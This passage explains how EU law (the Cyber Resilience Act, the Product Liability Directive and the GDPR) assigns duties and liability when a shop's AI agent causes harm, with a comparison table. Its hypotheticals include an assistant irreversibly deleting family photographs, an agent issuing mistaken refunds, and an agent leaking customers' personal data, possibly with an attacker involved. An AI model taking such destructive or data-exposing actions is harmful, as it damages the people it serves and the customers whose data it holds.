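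The shop has no duties as a manufacturer under the Act if it only uses the agent in its own business. If it sold the agent to other shops as software, it would become a manufacturer and would have to provide secure defaults of its own.

The new Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. Through member states' national laws, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether customers download it or use it as a hosted service. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for defects the software causes.

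| Source | Binding? | Commercial frameworks | Hosted services | Non-commercial open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and OWASP publications | No | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, secure defaults from 11 December 2027 | Covered | Covered only as part of a product | Exempt, with light duties for some supporting organisations |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, for products supplied after 9 December 2026 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

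The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim. If a personal assistant deletes someone's family photographs and they can't be recovered for free, the owner may have a claim. The shop can't use the Directive to recover mistaken refunds, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

Security defaults can still affect such a claim, because courts have to consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. A supplier can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability towards an injured person. Microsoft's statement that customers bear the liability for its browser tool may affect which company pays in the end, but not an individual's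 rights under the Directive.

The shop's own legal duties come mainly from other laws. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, it normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities after it learns that its agent has leaked customers' personal data. A cloud provider that processes the data for the shop must report a leak to the shop without undue delay, so the shop should make sure these reports reach someone who can act on them, even at a weekend.
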